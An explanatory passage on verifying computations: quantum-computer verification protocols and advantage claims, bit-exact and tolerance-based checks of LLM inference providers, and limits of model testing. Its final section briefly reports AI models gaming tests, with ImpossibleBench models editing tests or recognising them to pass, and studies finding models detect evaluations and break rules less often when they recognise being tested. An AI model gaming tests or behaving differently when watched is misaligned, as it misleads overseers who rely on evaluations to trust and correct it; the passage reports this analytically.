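Earlier protocols rejected a machine as soon as they detected any error, so they would have rejected every real machine. This protocol tolerates noise as long as an honest machine stays below the limit. The client can check this by running tests beforehand, as *Error Mitigation of BQP Computations using Measurement-Based Verification* (2023) suggests. But the limit is hard to meet, because if one operation in 1,000 goes wrong and each error spoils the test, an eighth of the tests will fail once a round has about 133 operations.

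The guarantee holds however much computing power the server has and however it attacks. It does require the client's device to work and to keep its angles secret. To show that an honest but noisy server will pass, Leichtle and colleagues also assume that the noise in one round doesn't carry over to the next.

### A verifier without quantum equipment

Most users have no device for sending qubits. In 2004 Daniel Gottesman asked whether someone with only an ordinary computer could verify a quantum computation. For years, the known methods required either giving the verifier a small quantum device or questioning two quantum computers that couldn't communicate. *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations* (Mahadev, 2018) showed how to verify a single quantum computer's work with an ordinary computer.

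Mahadev's protocol builds on a known way of turning a yes-or-no question into a test of a quantum state. If the answer is yes, the prover can prepare a state that passes the test, and if it is no, every state is likely to fail. The test measures each qubit in one of two ways. The standard measurement reads 0 or 1, and the Hadamard measurement depends on how the amplitudes of 0 and 1 combine. The verifier can't measure qubits, so the prover has to do it. She used cryptography to stop the prover from choosing the results.

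For each qubit that needs a Hadamard measurement, the verifier sends the prover a function in which every output y comes from exactly two inputs, one paired with the qubit value 0 and the other with 1. Finding both inputs for the same y is too hard even for a quantum computer, but the verifier can find them with a secret key. The prover links its qubit to the function, measures the output and sends y to the verifier. This commits the prover to a state before it receives the verifier's question.

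The verifier then picks one of two requests at random. In a test round, the prover must return an input that gives y, which the verifier checks by calculating the function. In the other kind of round, the prover measures everything in the Hadamard basis and returns a bit and a string. Suppose the two inputs are 101 and 011, which differ in the first two positions, and the prover returns the bit 1 and the string 100. The string has one 1 in those two positions, which is an odd number, so the verifier flips the bit and records 0. A prover that knows only one of the inputs can't tell whether the verifier will flip the bit, so it can't control which bit is recorded.

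For qubits that need the standard measurement, the verifier sends a different function, which gives each input a different output. The output y reveals the qubit's value to anyone with the key. The prover can't distinguish the two kinds of function, so it can't determine which measurement the verifier has chosen.

All this depends on one assumption, that quantum computers can't efficiently solve a problem called learning with errors. The problem is to find secret whole numbers from many equations that involve them, each with a small random error added. Without the errors, schoolbook algebra would solve it. Nobody has found an efficient method that handles the errors, or proved that none exists. A prover with such a method could find both inputs and choose its results.

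According to *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations with Efficient Verifier* (2019), a cheating prover can pass a single run of the protocol with probability at most 3/4. The chance of passing fifty runs in succession is less than one in a million. The resources needed for the cryptography are a greater obstacle. The prover has to calculate the functions on its qubits without disturbing them, and *A game of quantum advantage* (2020) expected such protocols to need machines that correct their own errors. Hangleiter estimates that related cryptographic tests need close to the same resources as factoring.

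### Results that another machine can repeat

Since these protocols are out of reach, researchers have recently looked for tasks that give the user more to check than a list of random strings. One option is to measure a number instead of drawing a sample. In *Constructive interference at the edge of quantum ergodic dynamics*, Google Quantum AI and collaborators (2025) ran a circuit forwards, disturbed some distant qubits, and ran the circuit backwards. They then disturbed the qubit they wanted to measure and repeated the sequence. Without the disturbances, that qubit would return to its starting value. How far it ends up from that value shows how information has spread among the qubits.

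The result is an average over many runs, so a second good quantum computer should produce the same value. Google called the result "verifiable" for this reason. The word has a weaker meaning here than in Mahadev's work, where the verifier needs no second quantum computer and the prover may be dishonest.

Google's researchers compared their machine's results with exact calculations for circuits of up to 40 qubits. They focused on the part that comes from interference between different routes. On 40 qubits, the machine's signal was 3.9 times as large as its errors, compared with 1.1 times for an approximate classical method. For a simpler version of the measurement, the classical method did about as well as the machine. They then measured 65-qubit circuits for which they knew no feasible classical method.

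The accuracy of the 65-qubit values is extrapolated from the smaller circuits. Google's researchers also multiplied their measurements by a correction factor to make up for noise. A second machine that used the same correction could repeat any mistake in it.

IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* describes two experiments from July 2026 that illustrate this. The company Algorithmiq made a related measurement on 56 qubits. Classical methods from at least three leading groups gave inconsistent answers for it. Algorithmiq's results were consistent across what were effectively five quantum computers with different kinds of noise, which makes a fault in one machine an unlikely explanation, but it applied the same correction method to all five. Another company, Qedma, used two independent correction methods on circuits of up to 74 qubits and repeated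 part of the experiment on a different manufacturer's machine. Qedma's evidence is better, at least for the part it repeated.

### Circuits with a planted answer

Another option is to build a circuit that looks random but returns one particular string far more often than any other. Aaronson and Zhang (2024), in *On verifiable quantum advantage with peaked circuit sampling*, proposed such "peaked" circuits as a test of quantum computers. If that string has a probability of 10 per cent, a correct machine has a 99 per cent chance of returning it at least once in 44 runs. Someone guessing among 2⁵⁰ strings would practically never find it. The verifier only has to look for the string, without assuming anything about the machine.

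The verifier must assume that nobody can find the string by studying the circuit. One way to plant a string is to follow a random circuit with a disguised version of its reverse, so that the second half nearly undoes the first. Gharibyan, Mullath and colleagues described an experiment with planted strings in *Heuristic Quantum Advantage with Peaked Circuits* (2025). They called the advantage "heuristic" because they could not connect their circuits to the theoretical results on the hardness of random peaked circuits.

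Their caution was justified. Within six months, *Efficient Classical Simulation of Heuristic Peaked Quantum Circuits* (2026) reported that an ordinary computer could simulate the circuits. The paper attributes this to the planting method rather than the disguise, because a circuit that nearly undoes itself has too much structure. Better disguises might therefore not help. The paper recommends circuits whose likely string is the solution to a hard problem, as in Shor's algorithm, so that nobody has to plant the answer.

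*Complexity and hardness of random peaked circuits* (2025) gives three requirements for a convincing experiment: current quantum computers can run it, ordinary computers can't, and someone can check the result. It notes that most proposals meet at most two. Google's random circuits can't be checked directly, Shor's algorithm needs better quantum computers, and the planted circuits turned out to be too easy for ordinary computers.

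### A lower bound on fidelity

In July 2026, researchers at IBM and the University of Chicago claimed to have met all three requirements in *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026). They start with a Clifford circuit, which uses only certain gates whose effects an ordinary computer can track, so its fidelity can be measured. They then add T gates, which make the circuit hard to simulate, and work out how far the fidelity could have fallen. The revised experiment has 64 qubits, 73 layers of gates and 314 T gates.

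Twelve further qubits check for errors during the run, and the researchers discard every run with a detected error. In the fidelity measurements, they kept about one run in 2,600. They put T gates only where the gates can't affect the checks, so the same faults go undetected with or without T gates.

To see how the bound works, take 1,000 runs of the Clifford circuit that passed the checks. Suppose 370 had no fault, 10 had a fault that happened to leave the final state unchanged, and 620 had a fault that spoiled it. The fidelity is then 0.38. With the T gates added, the 370 runs are still good. The 10 harmless faults may now do damage, and the 620 harmful ones can't do worse than before. The fidelity is therefore at least 0.37. In general,

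$$F_{\text{with T gates}}\ \ge\ F_{\text{Clifford}}-h$$

where h is the share of accepted runs with a harmless fault.

Martiel and colleagues measured the fidelity of the Clifford circuit as 0.38, using 80 randomly chosen measurements with known correct results and 250,000 runs of each. They simulated faults to estimate that h is at most about 0.01. After allowing for uncertainty in both figures, they concluded with 95 per cent confidence that the fidelity of the hard circuit was at least 0.349. The machine produced 1,389 accepted samples in 14.5 minutes.

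This is a much better basis than extrapolating from small circuits, because the two circuits have the same size and ran on the same qubits, with their runs interleaved over five hours. But IBM's claim that the computation "carries enough information to certify its own quality" is too strong, since the paper calls the certificate device-dependent. The certificate relies on the assumptions that the same noise affects both circuits and that the T gates add none. The researchers also randomise the gates to make the noise behave like random, separate faults, as the proof requires.

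The bound would be false if T gates introduced a type of error that the checks can't detect, or if the noise consisted mainly of faults that are harmless in this particular Clifford circuit. They consider both unrealistic. They tested the bound with only 5 added T gates, where they could still measure the fidelity, and then with 75, where they could still calculate a score like Google's. Both results agreed with the bound. That makes an accidental failure unlikely, although a dishonest operator could pass these tests and still cheat in the main run.

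The claim that the circuit was beyond ordinary computers did not last. The July version had 70 qubits in a line, 70 layers and 468 T gates, with a fidelity bound of 0.284. IBM called the computation "beyond the practical reach of classical computers" in a press release that appeared in The Quantum Insider's *IBM and University of Chicago Demonstrate Verified Logical Quantum Computation*. In August, Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026) calculated the exact probabilities of all 2,051 published strings in 37.3 minutes on 256 GPUs (*Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*).

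A direct simulation goes through the circuit layer by layer and may have to store 2⁷⁰ numbers. Manabe and colleagues instead went along the row qubit by qubit, keeping a table that describes how the qubits already covered affect the next one over the whole run. Neighbouring qubits in the row interact in only half of the 70 layers, so the table never needs more than 2³⁵ numbers, which fit in the memory of eight GPUs. The number of T gates makes no difference to this method. IBM's own unrestricted search had found a shortcut that needed a table of 2⁴³ numbers.

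The exact probabilities from the simulation also let Manabe and colleagues run the check that had been missing. They calculated a logarithmic version of the score, which came to 0.350, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.298 to 0.403. If the score is a fair guide to fidelity here, the machine's fidelity was at least as high as IBM's bound. The team also estimated that an ordinary computer could match a fidelity of 0.284 with only 583 of the 2,051 calculations, which would take 10.6 minutes on the same GPUs, compared with 16.1 minutes on the quantum computer.

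Martiel and colleagues responded by joining the ends of the row to form a ring, which produced the 64-qubit version. A table that covers part of a ring has two edges instead of one, so it needs roughly twice as many binary digits to label its entries. Manabe and colleagues judge that the exact methods they considered can't practically simulate the new circuit. Their judgement isn't independent, because they have since joined the revised IBM paper as co-authors. According to that paper, simulation methods are likely to improve.

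## Rounding differences when neural networks are run

Two correct runs of the same neural network can give different answers because of rounding, even though an ordinary chip makes no random choices when it multiplies matrices. In exact arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ and 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) both equal 0.1, but a computer returns 0 for the first and 0.1 for the second.

Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent, as in 1.23 × 10². The usual 64-bit format keeps about 16 significant digits. Writing out 10²⁰ + 0.1 in full takes 22 digits, so the computer rounds the sum to 10²⁰ and loses the 0.1. Computing (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 0.1 instead of (10²⁰ + 0.1) − 10²⁰ avoids the loss.

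### How the order of additions changes a matrix product

Each entry of a matrix product is a sum, so it can also depend on the order of addition. The shopping matrices are too small to show this, because 15 + 28 needs no rounding. Suppose a purchase has four items costing 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and the computer keeps only three significant digits. The exact total is 101.2.

If the computer adds from left to right, it rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and the total rounds back to 100 after each of the other two 0.4s is added. If it splits the sum between two processor cores, the first core rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and the second adds 0.4 + 0.4 and gets exactly 0.8. Adding the two results gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Both methods follow the row-by-column rule and round correctly at every step.

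Real formats usually keep more digits, but the sums are also much longer. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which a program added eight numbers whose exact sum is zero 10,000 times, each time in a random order. The program produced 102 different results, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero. Neural networks often store their numbers in 16-bit formats, which keep only two or three decimal digits, although the chips use more digits while adding.

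### Why a language model changes its answer

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. A setting called the temperature controls how randomly the program chooses among these tokens. When a developer sets it to zero, the program always picks the token with the highest score. Even then, the same prompt often gets different replies, although the program no longer chooses at random.

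Some GPU operations, called atomic additions, add the results from many cores as they arrive, so the order of addition is unpredictable. This is a common explanation for rounding differences between runs, but language models normally use no atomic additions when they produce text. When Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every bit of the results agreed.

The order of addition also changes with the size of the batch, the group of user requests that a server processes together. The server's software picks a fast way to multiply matrices for each batch size. Each core can compute whole entries by itself when the batch is large, but a small batch may have too few entries to keep every core busy, so the software splits each sum between cores, as in the example with four items. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a user's reply can depend on how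 many other people are using the service.

Thinking Machines showed the effect by multiplying one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The results for that row differed by up to 1,669. This is only rounding error, since each result was the sum of 4,096 products of up to a million in size. Repeating the test on the same GPU gave the same difference every time.

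The text of other users' requests seems not to matter. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that it never affected the first request. Batches of 4 and 5 requests sometimes gave identical results, and batch size made no difference when a model was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens.

Rounding usually changes the scores too little to affect the choice of token. But if two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change can reverse their order. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the replies may have little in common from that point on.

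Thinking Machines gave a model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different replies, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Such differences can change a model's test results. One example is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before answering. At temperature zero and in a common 16-bit format, its accuracy varied by up to 9 per cent and its response length by up to 9,000 tokens, depending on the batch size and the number and type of GPUs. A difference of a few points between two models may therefore come from the hardware. With 32-bit calculations, rounding errors are smaller and reverse fewer near-ties, but they still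 occur.

### Making every run identical

A user can check a provider's reply by running the stated model on the same prompt and comparing the results. This takes far less computing than a cryptographic proof, but a different reply might mean that the provider used a cheaper model, that a chip was faulty, or only that the server was busier.

One solution is to remove the harmless differences by making routines batch-invariant, which means that a request's numerical result doesn't depend on how many other requests the server processes with it. Thinking Machines did this for matrix products by dividing the work the same way for every batch size.

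Attention, the part of the model that calculates how strongly each token should draw on earlier ones, is harder to make batch-invariant. Its sums run over all the earlier tokens, which would take a single core too long. The software normally splits each sum into as many pieces as it needs to keep the cores busy, so 1,000 tokens might become four pieces of 250. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the pieces instead, so 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however many cores are free.

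With these routines, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. The matrix routine was about 20 per cent slower than NVIDIA's standard one. The server as a whole slowed down more. In a test with a smaller model, it took 42 seconds instead of 26 to handle 1,000 requests, and 55 seconds before the company improved the attention routine. The company had not tried hard to make the routines fast. Cankaya reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek has since built batch-invariant libraries for its V4 models and claims that they slow the models very little. This suggests that most of the slowdown is avoidable, though the only evidence given is the developer's own claim.

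The verifier needs the weights, the prompt, the settings, any random seed, the same software and the same type of GPU. It runs the model once and compares the results. If even one bit differs, the two runs differed in some way, so nobody has to decide how large a difference is acceptable.

Identical results are also useful in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers and a training program adjusts the model's weights to favour the better ones. The two steps usually run on different software, which rounds differently, so the training program adjusts a slightly different model from the one that wrote the answers. In one of Thinking Machines' experiments, this mismatch made the model's performance collapse partway through training. Training went smoothly when the company either applied a statistical correction or made the two programs produce results that were identical to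 the last bit.

### Reproducing the hardware's rounding

Providers can also keep their fastest routines and leave it to the verifier to match them. Cankaya ran unmodified software on rented NVIDIA GPUs and found that repeated runs agreed on every bit if these conditions stayed the same:

- the GPU model
- the weights, in the number format the provider used
- the way the provider divided the model among GPUs
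- the software versions
- the batch size at each step

Different copies of the same GPU model gave identical results, except when running some neural networks with weights compressed to integers. Cankaya traced these differences to routines that use atomic additions. Moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of NVIDIA's software changed one network's intermediate values by 1 to 5 per cent, while moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on the GPU tested.

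Most of these conditions rarely change while a service is running, so the provider has to record only the batch size at each step. This is one whole number, or a few if the provider processes some prompts while generating replies to others. The verifier then repeats the run under the recorded conditions.

A verifier without the right GPU can simulate it on an ordinary processor, but only if it knows exactly how the GPU rounds. NVIDIA doesn't publish all the details, so Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked them out in *Hawkeye* from carefully chosen sums. In one test, the GPU added 1, −1 and a tiny number. On the Ampere generation of GPUs, the result was 2⁻²⁴ when the tiny number was 2⁻²⁴, but 0 when it was 2⁻²⁵, so the GPU keeps 24 binary digits while adding. The result was also 0 when the tiny number was three quarters of 2⁻²⁴. Rounding to the nearest value would have given 2⁻²⁴, so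 the GPU must cut off the extra digits.

In another test, Badash and colleagues found the order in which chips add products. They gave some products large values that cancelled out and made the others tiny. If the large products had no effect on the result, the chip must have added them up as a separate group. Ampere chips add the first eight products to the running total, then the next eight. The newer Hopper chips add all sixteen at once.

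The resulting simulator matched the GPUs exactly on 100,000 random products of 16 × 16 matrices. It is slow, taking 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an Apple processor. At that speed, the matrix products for a text of 4,000 tokens and a model with 4 billion weights would take roughly three hours. An auditor who checks only a few replies might accept that.

*Hawkeye* covers only matrix products, while Cankaya's simulator also covers the other operations in a small language model. For exponentials, Cankaya recorded the chip's output for every possible 32-bit input in a table. In a test on 4,000 tokens, the simulator exactly reproduced all 71 million intermediate values in an attention calculation. A verifier could check a run by comparing a short hash of one late intermediate result with the provider's hash of the same result.

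The simulator doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Most of the leading models are of this type. The simulator also lacks some proprietary routines that NVIDIA's software occasionally chooses for short texts on Hopper chips.

Both projects measured how well honest runs agree, but not how often the method catches a dishonest provider. In principle, it catches any change that alters a number in the comparison, but not a false record that leaves the numbers unchanged. For example, if batches of four and five requests give the same results, a provider can process five and report four undetected.

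### Accepting differences within a bound

Exact comparison is impractical if the provider uses several kinds of GPU or won't disclose its software. The verifier can then accept small differences and reject large ones. The theory of rounding gives one possible limit. Suppose a computer adds n numbers $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and gets $\hat s$, while the exact sum is s. If u is the largest relative error in one rounding step, then for any order of additions

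$$|\hat s-s|\le\frac{(n-1)u}{1-(n-1)u}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|x_i|$$

With three significant digits, u is 0.005. For the items costing 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, the bound is 0.015/0.985 × 101.2, or about 1.54. Both 100 and 101 are within 1.54 of the exact total, 101.2, as they should be, but so is 102, which no order of additions can produce.

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound together with a tighter one based on measurements. Its system checks a model in five steps.

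1. The model's owner splits it into its basic operations, such as matrix products, and runs them on several types of GPU. For each operation, the owner publishes a limit of three times the largest differences measured, along with a fingerprint of the weights.
2. The provider runs the model on a user's request and publishes a fingerprint of the input and output.
3. Anyone may repeat the run during a set period. If nobody objects, the result stands.
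4. If a challenger finds too large a difference, the provider divides the operations into parts and the challenger picks the first part whose output is outside the limits. They divide that part again, and continue until one operation is left.
5. The challenger shows that this operation breaks the theoretical bound. If it doesn't, a committee repeats the operation and votes according to the tighter limits.

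The software settings for this slowed a model with 8 billion weights by 0.3 per cent. A dispute took 11 to 13 rounds, each of which divided the operations in half. The challenger did 0.39 to 1.24 times as much computing as one run of the model, on top of the run that exposed the difference. The system adds little computing because most results go unchallenged, but a result that nobody repeats has not been checked.

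Yao and colleagues also tested whether a dishonest provider could make the 8-billion-weight model choose a different next token by altering the intermediate values as far as the limits allowed. Under the theoretical bound, up to 12.6 per cent of their attempts succeeded. Under a version of the bound that accounts for rounding errors partly cancelling out, at most 2.4 per cent did. Under the measured limits, no attempt succeeded.

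None of 1,000 honest runs caused a false alarm, so the false alarm rate for similar inputs is probably below 0.3 per cent. The result for attacks is less general, because someone may find a better attack. The tests used 32-bit arithmetic. A provider that uses 16-bit formats would produce larger rounding differences, so the owner would have to set wider limits.

### Checking the tokens alone

TAO needs the intermediate values from inside the model. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that needs only the reply, the weights and the provider's settings, including the random seed. Many programs choose each token by adding random noise to every candidate's score and picking the highest total. The check relies on this method, because a verifier who knows the seed can add the same noise.

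The verifier puts the prompt and the finished reply through its own copy of the model in one pass, which is often three to five times faster than writing the reply. At each position, it compares the token it would have picked with the one the provider sent:

$$\delta=(\ell_v+T g_v)-(\ell_p+T g_p)$$

Here ℓ is a token's score, g is its noise, T is the temperature, v is the verifier's token and p is the provider's. If the tokens are the same, δ is zero. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the verifier's token has a score of 12.0 and noise of 0.5, while the provider's has a score of 11.8 and noise of 0.6. Rounding could easily cause the resulting gap of 12.5 − 12.4 = 0.1, but a gap of 5 would be suspicious.

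In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. The verifier caps the largest gaps, then averages all the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the averages from honest runs. The check requires no extra work from the provider.

A provider can save money by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which makes the model slightly worse. With 300 tokens from each, the compressed version of a 30-billion-weight model had a higher average gap than the uncompressed version in 99.9 per cent of comparisons. When the verifier could reject at most 1 per cent of samples from the uncompressed version, detection was a little weaker, scoring 0.977 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 1,000 tokens, the score was 1.0000.

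Smaller changes are harder to detect. The verifier needed thousands of tokens to detect that the provider had compressed only the stored attention data, to 8 bits. With 10,000 tokens, it could detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 if both sides used the same equipment, but not if honest runs could come from different types of GPU.

The seed also makes cheating harder. A simpler check measures only how likely the provider's tokens are, on average, under the trusted model. A provider with a compressed model can pass this check by adjusting the temperature until the average looks right. The same trick failed against the comparison of individual tokens.

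### Choosing the bound

Suppose a verifier rejects any 300-token reply that contains even one gap above a certain bound. Karvonen and colleagues published the distribution of gaps for the model Llama 3.1 8B, both for an honest provider and for one that used 4-bit weights. The table shows the effect of different bounds. Its figures assume that tokens are independent and exclude the few that the verifier's settings would have ruled out.

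| Largest gap allowed | Honest replies rejected | 4-bit replies accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 26% | under 5% |
| 1.77 | 3% | between 5% and 74% |
| 4.55 | under 0.3% | 97% |

If the verifier rejected every reply containing a token with a gap above 0.12, it would wrongly reject about a quarter of 300-token replies from honest providers. Only one of their tokens in 1,000 exceeds that bound, but the chance that all 300 stay below it is 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74 per cent. With a bound of 4.55, the verifier would almost never reject an honest provider's reply, but a provider using the compressed model would also nearly always pass, because only one token in 10,000 from that model exceeds the bound. Averaging the gaps works better because the compressed model produces many moderate ones, which add up over a long text.

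The bound also depends on which runs count as honest. For the 30-billion-weight model, Karvonen and colleagues also ran the uncompressed weights on software from Hugging Face. The average gap was 0.06, compared with 0.05 for the 4-bit version on the usual software, so a bound on the average that accepted the Hugging Face runs would also have accepted the 4-bit version. They left the Hugging Face runs out of their main honest group and concluded that users have to decide for themselves whether such a difference is acceptable. Measuring the difference can't settle this, because it depends on what the customer agreed to.

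They faced the same question when they tested five commercial services that offered Llama 3.1 8B, using 2,000 prompts at temperature zero, where no seed is needed. Groq's replies were close to those of the uncompressed model. SiliconFlow's resembled those of an 8-bit version, which is what it advertised. The other three differed more. Two of them added an older set of standard instructions to each prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. Such a test can catch careless providers, but a dishonest one could evade it by running the full model only when the temperature is zero.

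For a more sensitive check, the provider can also send a compressed record of the model's internal values. With this record, two tokens were enough to detect the 4-bit version almost every time. But the record shows only that the right model processed the text. A provider could write any reply, run the right model on it and send a valid record. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend using both checks.

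### What a matching run shows

All these methods require the weights, so customers can use them only for models whose weights are public. For other models, customers depend on the provider or on an auditor with access.

If a reply passes an exact comparison, that is good evidence that the stated model produced it with the stated settings. If it passes a comparison with a tolerance, it came from that model or from one too similar for the test to distinguish. As with a cryptographic proof, neither result shows that the reply is true. If the model had given the wrong birthplace for Feynman while running with batch-invariant routines, all 1,000 replies would have contained the same mistake, and so would the verifier's. Without those routines, some replies gave "Queens, New York" and others "New York City". These don't match, but both are correct because Queens is part of New York City.

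## Whether a trained system has learned what was intended

A household that doesn't know shop X's prices could train a program to work them out from old receipts. The program predicts the cost of an order as

$$w_1\times\text{loaves}+w_2\times\text{bottles}$$

Training adjusts the weights w₁ and w₂ to reduce the loss, which here is the average squared difference between the predictions and the receipts. The household has always bought twice as many bottles as loaves. Its receipts total 19 for 1 loaf and 2 bottles, 38 for 2 and 4, and 57 for 3 and 6. The true prices, 5 and 7, fit these receipts exactly, but so does every other pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 19. These pairs predict different totals for 3 loaves and 4 bottles, which cost 43 at the true prices.

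| Price of a loaf | Price of a bottle | Loss on the receipts | Prediction for 3 loaves and 4 bottles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 43 |
| 3.8 | 7.6 | 0 | 41.8 |
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 39 |
| 19 | 0 | 0 | 57 |

Gradient descent, the standard training method, will arrive at 3.8 and 7.6 if both weights start at zero. Every receipt lists twice as many bottles as loaves, so each adjustment changes w₂ twice as much as w₁, and w₂ stays twice w₁. The hardware and the training program both worked correctly, and the loss is as low as it can be, but the prices are wrong.

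Adding one receipt for 3 loaves and 4 bottles would leave 5 and 7 as the only values that fit all the receipts. A neural network can have billions of weights and compute far more complicated functions. Many of these functions fit any given set of training examples, and nobody can list the extra examples needed to rule out all the unwanted functions.

### Learning a shortcut

A network has learned a shortcut when it relies on a feature that happens to predict the right answers in its training data but has little to do with the task. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a medical example, a network trained on X-rays from two American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34 per cent of the X-rays from one system and about 1 per cent of those from the other.

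The researchers measured how often the network gave a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia than to one without. It did so 93 per cent of the time on new X-rays from the same two hospital systems, but only 82 per cent of the time on X-rays from a third. Ranking the X-rays only by which of the two systems they came from would have scored 86 per cent. A network could tell the two systems apart almost perfectly from the images, which differ in details such as the markers that technicians place beside the patient. The researchers couldn't determine exactly how much the pneumonia network relied on such details, but heavy reliance on them would explain the drop at the third system.

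Language models that write code can take shortcuts too. Developers often train them by rewarding code that passes a set of tests, and code can pass without doing what the user asked. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests for existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. A model could then pass only by ignoring the instructions, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognised them. In one version, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time. A high pass rate can therefore come from the wrong behaviour, though the experiment doesn't show what in the training caused that behaviour, and newer models may behave differently.

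### What a test set establishes

Developers test a trained model on examples that they kept out of its training. Let a be the model's true accuracy, meaning the probability that it is right on a new example from the same source, and let â be its accuracy on n independent test examples. Hoeffding's inequality says that

$$\Pr\left(|\hat a-a|\ge\varepsilon\right)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

To be 95 per cent confident that the measured accuracy is within one percentage point of the true one, the tester sets the right-hand side to 0.05 and ε to 0.01:

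$$n=\frac{\ln 40}{2\times 0.01^2}\approx 18{,}400$$

This holds for any model, whatever its design or number of weights. Testers often need fewer examples, because the inequality allows for the worst case, an accuracy near 50 per cent. For a model that is right about 90 per cent of the time, the usual approximation gives about 3,500 examples. Halving the margin to half a percentage point requires four times as many.

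The calculation holds only if the developer chose the model before seeing its test results. A developer who tests 1,000 versions and keeps the best will tend to keep one whose score was raised by luck. To be equally confident that all 1,000 scores are within one point of their true values, the developer needs about 53,000 test examples.

If experts have to grade the answers by hand, an outside auditor may not be able to afford so many. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how the model's owner can do most of the grading even if the auditor doesn't trust the owner. In the simplest version, the auditor collects the examples and sends them to the owner, who reports which ones the model got right. The auditor then regrades a random selection.

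An owner who wants to add one percentage point to a score on 18,400 examples must misreport 184 of them. An auditor who regrades 300 has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false report. If the auditor finds none, the owner's score is probably at most two points too high, allowing one point for sampling error and one for undetected false reports. The sampling estimate and the audit can each fail with probability 5 per cent, so an exaggeration of more than two points goes undetected at most 10 per cent of the time.

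The owner's help reduces the amount of grading but not the number of fresh examples needed. Couteau and colleagues proved that this number must still grow with the square of the precision, unless the accuracy is close to 0 or 100 per cent. Honest graders may also disagree, for instance about whether a reply is harmful. Couteau and colleagues' protocol for this case requires the margin to be more than twice the average disagreement, so if the two sides disagree on 2 per cent of answers, the auditor can't use it to check a score to within 4 points.

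### When the test result doesn't carry over

Hoeffding's inequality covers only inputs from the same source as the test examples. A program that detects pedestrians might be right on 99.5 per cent of daytime images but only 40 per cent of night-time ones. If 1 per cent of the test images show night scenes, it will score 98.9 per cent on the test, but in a car that does half its driving at night, it will be right about 70 per cent of the time. A larger test set would only make the 98.9 per cent estimate more precise. The developer can test night scenes separately, but only after realising that they matter.

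The test result can also be misleading if test examples leak into the training data, because the model may memorise their answers. A model that can solve 70 per cent of new problems and has memorised 20 per cent of the test will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7, or 76 per cent. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* by writing about 1,200 new problems in the style of a popular school mathematics test. Some models did up to 8 percentage points worse on the new problems, while the best models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Couteau and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the auditor collects the examples after training ends and that the owner doesn't change the model afterwards. A public test can't satisfy the first assumption for models trained after its release.

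A system may also behave differently when it detects a test. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency reported that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position, and then turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which repeating the laboratory test would not have revealed.

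Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to recognise tests, but a language model can learn to do this from its training data. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Recognising a test doesn't by itself change a model's behaviour, but *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that some OpenAI models secretly broke rules less often when their reasoning mentioned being tested. Their good behaviour in tests they recognise is therefore weaker evidence of how they behave in real use.

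A tester can reduce this problem by drawing test inputs from real use, since a model can't distinguish a test from ordinary work if the inputs are alike. This is harder for dangerous situations, which testers usually have to invent.

### Proving that a label won't change

Formal verification covers every allowed input, so it doesn't depend on where the test examples came from. But it needs a specification, and for most neural networks researchers can only write down a narrow one. They take one input x and a small distance ε, and require the network to give the same label to every input whose numbers each differ from those of x by at most ε. For an image, this means that making each pixel slightly lighter or darker can't change the label.

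A tiny network shows how the proof works. Its image has two pixels, with brightness x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 2. The network calculates

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2)$$

and reports a pedestrian if h₁ is greater than h₂. For this image h₁ is 7 and h₂ is 3, so it reports a pedestrian. To prove that this won't change within a distance of 0.5, a verification tool can work with ranges instead of single numbers.

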